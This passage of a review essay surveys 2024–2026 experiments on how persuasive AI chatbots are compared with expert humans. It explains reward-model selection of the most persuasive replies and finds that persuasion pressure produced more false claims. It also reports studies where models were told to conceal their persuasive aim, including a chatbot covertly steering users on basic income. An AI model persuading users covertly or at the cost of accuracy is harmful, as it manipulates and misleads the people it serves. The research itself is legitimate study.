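Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees a clear trajectory in these studies and the ones that followed, from AI that matched ordinary people to AI that beats the best experts available. He is probably right about the direction, because newer experiments compared AI with stronger competitors, which should have reduced its lead. But they also used newer models and moved from single messages to live conversation, so we can't tell from the trend across studies how much of the gain came from the models themselves.

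### Four experiments against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for people who were more persuasive than AI. Their paper, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (which has also appeared as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*), reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team published its hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

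The four studies used six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. The first three studies covered ten policy questions in the UK. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers instructed the models to persuade mainly by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

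In Study 1, the AI systems competed against three groups of people. The weakest group was 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The second was 87 of the best performers from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. The third was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions.

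The debaters had several advantages. They voted on which policies everyone would argue about, and the team paid them for about eight hours of research. Both the debaters and the tournament winners could earn £1,000 for coming first, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to AI.

Debating contests and online tournaments differ from persuading people for a living, so Study 3 included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who were paid £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career.

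| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the topics 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the topics, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

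The table shows effects relative to a control group, taken from an analysis that combines the first three studies. The debaters look worse when compared only with the AI systems in their own study, which outperformed them by 6.0 points. On either comparison, the best-prepared group in the table had roughly 60% of the effect that AI had.

A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the team also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two studies. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below AI's average. Individual results are noisy with a limited number of conversations each, and the team's method pulls extreme results towards the group average, which might hide someone exceptional. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's. Chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as AI.

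This makes it unlikely that many debaters or Prolific workers can match AI in this setting. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of expert, since the team did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

AI was ahead on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger with people who started out opposed. It was 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement, and 3.7 points among people three quarters of the way up. People who already agree have less room to move, but the larger figure is the relevant one for a campaign trying to win over opponents.

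Some features of the experiments favoured AI. Canvassers are skilled at talking to people face to face, but here they had to type. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, whereas a real campaign worker could paste in a prepared paragraph. The human persuaders also could not start typing until their partner had replied. Finally, the participants were talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than any stranger, human or AI.

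It may have mattered less that participants did not know whether their partner was an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The debaters might have lost because they had never seen the AI they were competing against. For Study 2, the team invited them back and gave 43 of them a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. It also showed them what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool, then argued about the same policies again for the same prizes.

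With coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). AI still led them by 4.1 points. This does not rule out larger gains from longer training, since eight hours is short compared with the average of nine years they had spent learning to debate.

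Study 2 also added a version of the AI limited to roughly human speed and length. In Study 1, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2 points.

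AI's lead in these experiments seems to depend on how much and how fast it can write, probably because this lets it fit in more factual claims. The team changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The slowed AI still tied with the strongest human group in the study, international debaters who had chosen the topics, researched them for many hours and trained against the AI.

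An operator has no reason to slow down a text chatbot, but speaking would slow an AI down, because 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud. AI's lead might therefore be smaller in a phone call than in a text chat. None of the four studies tested this, and a voice could have advantages that text lacks.

### Donations and petitions

In Study 4, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action that costs people money, unlike changing a rating on a screen. They gave people a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

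People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimate of the 14.7 pence difference between them is more precise, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

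The sums at stake were tiny, and the money came from a bonus that the donors had only just received. AppcoUK's earlier campaigns raised about £36.50 per donor. It is not known whether Claude would still be ahead if it asked for that much, or for a monthly payment.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website to sign a petition. To do so, they had to give their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

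Two experiments included 14,779 people in total. AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of such research, with more than 80,000 participants. According to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about that review, signing rose from about 21% to about 40%. These levels fit only the second experiment, so they should not be taken as the result for all 14,779 people.

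If those levels are right, about 79 in every 100 people would not have signed without persuasion, and the conversation persuaded 19 of them, or roughly a quarter. This assumes that it deterred no one who would otherwise have signed.

It is unclear why the second experiment had the larger effect. It used newer models, replaced two of the eight petitions and tested new persuasive strategies. The new strategies cannot fully explain the difference, because both experiments used one strategy, giving information about the issue, and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to about 16.

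Persuasive AI had less effect on other actions. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to a persuasive AI donated 8 pence more from their bonus, which ranged from 50 pence to £4. Participants could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Talking to the AI added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the team excluded a petition on child poverty. The AI had a much larger effect on whether people stuck with a choice. When participants could switch the money they had raised to another charity, those who had talked to a persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the original one.

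The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they do not show that AI is better than people at collecting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that AI's effects were comparable or often larger, though the reviewed studies differed a great deal. The researchers in the petition experiments also instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and participants learned this only afterwards. People who know that a chatbot is campaigning may be more guarded.

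In the first petition experiment, the versions of the AI that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, which makes the opinion studies harder to interpret. Across the 15 versions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for an approach that let the model mix all the strategies.

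These correlations rest on very few data points, and the effects on signing varied little between strategies, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. But there is a plausible reason why changes in opinion might not predict changes in action. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and it won signatures mainly among people who did. Someone who already opposes factory farming has little room to change their opinion further, but may never have signed a petition. If a political party succeeded in using AI to win over opponents, that would be weak evidence that it could also use AI to get its own supporters to act, and vice versa.

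### Voters in three countries

It is harder to persuade people about candidates in a national election than about most petitions, because voters already know a lot about the candidates. Lin and colleagues ran their study before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates.

In the United States, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because most had held firm views of Donald Trump for years, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

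A shift of 4 points is smaller than the 13 points for policies but large for an election, roughly four times the effect of the video advertisements that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 presidential campaigns. Tadepalli also describes the effects across the three countries as several times larger than those of typical political advertising.

The comparison is between one conversation and one advertisement. An advertisement takes perhaps 30 seconds and reaches people who never asked to see it, whereas a conversation takes several minutes of attention, which the researchers had paid participants to give.

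### What remains months later

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion studies rated the same policies a second time. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero.

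AI therefore kept about a seventh of its effect. This counts against the suspicion that participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since few people would keep that up for half a year. AI's lead over humans also shrank to 1.5 points. The team had registered its plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up.

The effect on donations did not last in the same way. About four and a half months after the donation study, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. This matters little to a charity that collects the money at the end of the conversation, or to the organiser of a petition. A political party needs the effect to last until polling day, so it would do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or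 to repeat them.

Nobody knows yet how repeated conversations would change the effect. They might restore or strengthen it, but they would also give people more chances to notice when the AI is wrong, as quiz takers in a study by Liu and colleagues did within ten questions.

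## What makes AI persuasive and how far it could improve

An AI that is more persuasive than expert humans because it writes more, and faster, might owe that advantage to its size, its training, its instructions or what it knows about the listener. The largest attempt to separate these causes is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They randomly assigned the models' instructions, any extra training in persuasion and any personal information the models received about the participant.

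### How much each lever adds

The table gives the gain from each change in points on a 100-point agreement scale, next to the persuasive effect without the change.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, on openly available models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
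| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward model, on developers' own models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive. Earlier research had found no clear benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages with interactive and customised ones, and neither was clearly better than the generic messages. In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, AI did not perform significantly better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages. That comparison doesn't show whether conversation makes AI more persuasive, because humans may also persuade better when they can reply. The 2025 experiments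 with GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o were also large enough to detect a three-point gain, which a smaller study could easily miss.

After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the later contest with expert humans, only about a seventh of AI's effect remained after five to ten months, so opinions probably keep drifting back well after the first month.

Scale here means the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model's initial training on text. The relationship that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated amounts to

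*effect ≈ 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(training compute ÷ that of a leading model in May 2025)*

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same 1.59 points. A model with a hundred times the compute would reach about 13.8 points. Gaining ten points through scale alone would take roughly two million times the compute.

Even that estimate may be too high for commercial models. Among the openly available models, which the team had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points. Among models whose developers did the post-training, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase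 in scale. The difference evidently came from OpenAI's post-training, but outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed or whether it was aiming for persuasiveness.

Personal information added less than many people fear. The team tried three methods of using it, none of which added more than a point. The richest gave the AI a person's initial opinion, their written reasons for it, and details such as age, education and party. *Microtargeting*, the tailoring of messages to individuals or groups, can work only if different people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers disagree about how much they do. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to what a person has just said, so the experiments in a sense compared two tailored conversations. The 0.43 points are what a short profile adds to a conversation that is already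 tailored in this way. A chatbot with years of someone's private messages might gain more, but nobody has measured this.

### How the reward model picks a reply

The most deliberate attempt to make the models more persuasive used a *reward model*, a second AI that scores the first one's replies. It worked like this:

1. The team collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with each person's ratings before and after.
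2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the person's opinion would move.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.
5. When the participant answered, the process started again.

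The persuading model itself learns nothing from this. It produces the replies it would have produced anyway, and the reward model throws away the weaker ones. If the replies' true persuasive effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain at each turn is roughly

*gain ≈ r × σ × m*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects, r is the correlation between predicted and actual effects, and m is how far the best of the batch lies above the average, in standard deviations. The value of m is about 1.63 for 12 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and only 2.51 for 100, so writing more candidates soon stops being worthwhile. A better predictor or more varied candidates would help more.

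The formula may also explain why the reward model helped the developers' own models less. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that those models write more uniform replies, which would make σ small. Their procedure also compared only replies written under the same instructions. Letting the reward model choose between a story, a moral appeal and a list of facts would give it a wider range of replies, so the measured gains are probably a lower limit for this technique.

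The gain was largest for a small, free model. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied the reward model to Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator without access to the leading companies' products could therefore have nearly matched how persuasive those products were a few months earlier, if it could get the data.

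A simpler method, training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, produced a gain of 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that some of these conversations may have changed people's opinions a lot because those people were easy to persuade, so the AI's messages contained little worth imitating.

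### Facts as the main ingredient

Each model in the 2025 experiments followed one of eight sets of instructions. Some came from well-known theories of persuasion, such as *moral reframing*, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, and *deep canvassing*, which starts by drawing out the listener's own views. Both did worse than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which had an effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction.

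Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims the AI made in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims also changed opinions more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight sets of instructions to compare, the uncertainty interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect that came from the experimental changes, and 75% among developers' own models.

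The number of claims only partly explains how persuasive a model is. The reward model raised the open models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from choosing claims that suited the person better.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length in its contest with expert humans, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by 7. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining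 difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

It is still unclear why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. This last possibility would be the most worrying, because AI could then bypass people's judgement by giving them more arguments.

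The most serious contrary evidence comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, using two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The instruction to use information had no overall advantage. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5 much less so. The share of people taking GPT-5's side rose by 11.0 percentage points with the instruction and 20.4 without it. Opinions changed more in conversations where the AI urged people to do something, such as call a representative, but not in those where it relied more heavily on named sources and numbers.

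Chen and colleagues caution that the causation in this last pattern may be reversed, because an AI might suggest a phone call only to someone who is already being persuaded. They also had a model rate how prominent the evidence was on a scale from 1 to 5, which differs from counting claims, since a conversation can contain thirty assertions and no citations. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if people are persuaded by the amount of substance rather than the display of sources. But the same instruction added 27% to the persuasive effect of one set of models and nearly halved that of another, so it is not a dependable way to increase persuasion, and finding out how persuasive a new model is will require testing it.

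### What persuasion cost in accuracy

Most of what the models told people in the 2025 experiments was true. The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The trouble was that several of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate:

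| Change | Accurate claims without it | Accurate claims with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts, GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| Instruction to use facts, GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | 70% | 56% |
| Instruction to use facts, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 82% | 72% |

The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Instructing models to use facts produced more falsehoods, plausibly because a model asked for 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of ones it can state reliably and starts to produce claims that only sound right.

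To estimate what an operator could achieve by combining every method, Hackenburg and colleagues had a statistical model pick the 500 conversations it expected to be most persuasive, without seeing their results. The average effect of these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had started out opposed, it was 26.1 points. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate. In the average conversation it made 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

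This trade-off is only a tendency. Among models the team trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 contest, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. An operator who cares about the truth can probably have a highly persuasive AI that is mostly truthful, but one who measures only persuasion, as the reward model did, risks getting falsehoods without asking for them. The team found little sign that the falsehoods themselves made the AI more persuasive.

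### Why size mattered less for single messages

A year before the conversation experiments, much of the same team had reached a more reassuring conclusion. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages of about 200 words, written by 24 models on ten American political issues, on 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. But Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, which was many times larger and one of the best models at the time.

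The team tested what might make larger models more persuasive, such as using more moral or emotional language. The only feature that reliably predicted a model's effect was whether its messages were readable, stayed on topic and argued the assigned side. The smallest models often failed at this, and the largest never did. After the team controlled for this feature, model size made no detectable difference. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (March 2025), predicted that a model ten times larger than the leading ones would gain less than one point, according to a summary by Bocconi University.

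The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they describe the same kind of curve. "Sharply diminishing returns" and "1.59 points per tenfold increase" both mean that each further point takes several times as much computing power as the last. In the single-message study, a tenfold increase in parameters went with about 2.9 extra points on average, which is a steeper slope. But much of that gain came from models as small as 70 million parameters learning to write a coherent paragraph, and further scaling can't repeat it.

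The format also matters, because nearly any competent model can fill 200 words with decent arguments, and a better model has no room to add more. A conversation gives a capable model more to do well, since it can answer objections it could not have predicted and bring in dozens more facts. The 2024 paper suggested that larger models might have abilities that a 200-word message could not bring out. It estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for such messages. AI has since exceeded that in conversation, though on other issues and in another country.

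### Is there a ceiling?

People who argue about a ceiling on AI persuasion often mean different things. Some claim that the average shift from a short text conversation will level off, and the experiments are directly relevant to this. Others claim that no AI will gain the kind of hold on people that a cult leader has, which a nine-minute chat cannot test. The most extreme claim against a ceiling is that a sufficiently intelligent system could find words to make anyone do anything. No measurement comes close to testing this, and an average shift of 14 points on a policy question neither supports it nor rules it out.

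The evidence suggests that AI's persuasiveness in short conversations will grow slowly. Additional computing power and candidate replies bring diminishing returns, and additional claims probably do too. In the 2026 contest, going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling if the extra claims were the whole cause. The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read. Another doubling would take about a quarter of an hour to read, however fast the AI wrote, and many people would skim it or leave.

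Newer models are not clearly more persuasive either. The AI systems in the 2026 contest were up to a year newer than those in the 2025 experiments and made more claims per conversation than even the most persuasive versions in those experiments, but their effect was about 14 points, compared with 15.9. This is weak evidence because the issues and control groups differed, but it does not suggest rapid growth in persuasiveness.

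A more general argument is that persuasion may resemble noughts and crosses, where even perfect play cannot force a win. In chess, by contrast, a much stronger player wins nearly every game, and the best programs now beat any human. The human results fit this idea. Within each group of human persuaders, true ability had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, and years of competitive debating gave an advantage of less than four points over an untrained person. But it is risky to infer a limit for AI from these figures. They would have suggested a limit near 10 points for a text conversation, the highest estimate for any individual human, and AI exceeded that by about four points by doing something no human could do.

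#### Defences against persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the best-known argument that people are hard to persuade, most fully in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Humans have always faced others who wanted to mislead them. If listening had usually harmed the listener, people would have stopped listening, and there would have been no point in speaking. Mercier therefore expects people to have evolved to check what they hear against what they already believe, and to judge whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. He argues that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they go against what people already think. In his view, many strange beliefs survive because they serve a group or justify what its members wanted to do anyway, so arguing against such a belief does not address the reason people hold it.

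Some of the evidence fits this account well. Facts and reasons persuaded people most, and techniques aimed at their identity or emotions persuaded them less. Group loyalty also gives people some protection against persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 try to talk 2,144 Americans out of misconceptions about economic policy. A short warning that it was biased against the participant's own party cut the model's persuasive effect by 28%.

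But most of the effect remained despite the warning. Group loyalty reduced the effect without eliminating it, at least for economic misconceptions, which are central to few people's lives. Mercier's evolutionary argument also has a weakness, because defences that evolved against human speakers may depend on signs that an AI can produce without effort. A person who answers every objection patiently, at length and with figures has usually worked to understand the subject, but a language model answers this way whether or not it is right. The argument gives good reason to doubt that people are gullible in general, but less reason to expect their defences to work against AI.

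#### Practice and data

An AI may also lack the practice it needs to improve. Language models learn about people mainly by training on text people wrote, which teaches them to predict people but gives them little experience of trying to change someone's mind and seeing the result. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and get a clear result from each, but an AI learning to persuade needs real people, and the results are noisy. If two versions of an AI differed by one point in persuasive effect, and people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, telling the versions apart would take about 10,000 people for each, without adjusting for initial opinions.

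Cost is a fairly weak obstacle, at least for short conversations. At £12 an hour, the typical pay in the 2026 experiments, 56,283 quarter-hour sessions would cost about £170,000. A large company or a government could pay for a hundred times as many. But money can't easily buy quick feedback on the outcomes that matter most to a persuader, such as how someone votes next year or whether they stay loyal to a cause. An AI that learns from ratings taken straight after a chat will get better at changing those ratings, but may not get better at changing the later outcomes.

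Simulated people are one way around the shortage. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that practised on a single listener simulated by a language model. It also became more persuasive to two language models it had never practised on, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. It was still less persuasive than leading models, and success with simulated listeners is only indirect evidence of success with humans. How well the approach works depends on how realistic the simulations are, and they should become more realistic as models get better at predicting people.

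Companies with very large user bases have another source of data on what persuades people. Some users tell a chatbot when it has changed their minds. These remarks are unreliable, because people may agree out of politeness or to end the conversation. But a company can randomly assign users different versions of its chatbot and compare what they go on to do, such as what they buy. This would let it train a model using effects on real behaviour, on a scale that no academic team could match. The UK's AI Security Institute does not allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts marked with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive model.

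#### Voice, long contact and extreme cases

Voice and video may add less to persuasion than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging, and attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. The effect of long-term contact is the bigger unknown, since most human influence does not come from a single conversation.

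The strongest reason to doubt a low ceiling on persuasion is what some people have already achieved. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, his settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison taken on his orders. Con artists have talked intelligent people into handing over everything they own. Experiments that measure shifts on a 100-point agreement scale capture nothing like this, so they clearly do not show the limit of what one person can get another to do.

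It is less clear how much of this was due to skill with words. Jones had years to work on his followers and had moved them to a remote settlement where he controlled their food, money and news. Armed guards stood by at the end, and about a third of the dead were children. His followers had also chosen to join him, while far more people heard him preach and did not. Confidence tricksters likewise approach many people and concentrate on the few who respond.

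An AI could copy Jones's search for receptive people more easily than it could isolate them. It could talk to millions of people, notice who responded, and focus on them. It could therefore find more followers than Jones did without being more persuasive with any one person. This risk would barely show up in an average effect measured across thousands of ordinary volunteers, because a handful of people who changed completely would hardly move the average.

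## Whether effects in experiments carry over to whole populations

People in survey experiments discuss a subject the researchers chose, but most people who open a chatbot at home want help with a recipe, a spreadsheet or a holiday. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to slip political arguments into such everyday conversations. Over eight weeks, it moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one openly persuasive conversation.

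### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The team built its own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it and were paid for weekly tasks such as planning a trip. The team then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to a control group, a stealth group or an overt group.

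The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or the effects of AI. In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's initial view of UBI, but only in passing, at most once in a relevant conversation, and only where this would not arouse suspicion. The control and overt groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. Participants in all three groups were paid for having at least ten conversations a week.

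In the final survey, the overt group had one conversation in which an AI tried to change their minds about UBI. Everyone else talked to an AI about something unrelated. The last row of the table shows answers to a question about a UBI of $1,500 a month, counted as if they were votes.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
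| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in "votes" for the AI's side, percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and only in a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the study, which included only one of the three UBI questions, detected no effect. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Even the top of that range is only about a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation, so chance cannot explain the gap between the two effects.

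### Why the effect shrank

Many people in the stealth group never heard the argument. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it, though Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Other issues would have offered fewer openings, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

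Those who did hear the argument were not moved much either. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the AI argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who heard it:

*0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

This assumes that the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never heard the argument. The result is still only a fifth of the overt effect. Timing probably explains part of the remaining difference. The team measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many stealth arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the equivalent estimate was 0.14.

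If that figure is right, three factors multiply to produce the tenfold gap: many people never heard the argument (a factor of about two), its effect faded (another two), and the message was weaker (two and a half). The split between fading and weakness is uncertain because people were not randomly assigned to talk about money the day before a survey. A weaker message is still plausible, since the sentences that mentioned UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. That left little room for the facts that make AI persuasive in longer chats.

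Hidden instructions had a larger effect when participants were certain to discuss the topic. Earlier in the study, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Secrecy therefore does not prevent persuasion. In the UBI test, the chatbot also had to wait for the subject to come up and then keep its argument short.

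Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and users might notice. Even the restrained chatbot in this experiment made people slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They sent about as many messages as the control group, but they were paid to have ten conversations a week, which would have kept many people who wanted to leave. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how many customers a real company would lose.

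Other features of the design limit what the study can show about a determined company. The team changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train the model to persuade, although post-training can add several points. Participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. However, opinions on UBI were easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. The study is good evidence against estimating population-wide effects by multiplying the effect of a laboratory conversation by the number of chatbot users, but weaker evidence about what a company willing to take more risks could achieve.

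### A text campaign to a million voters

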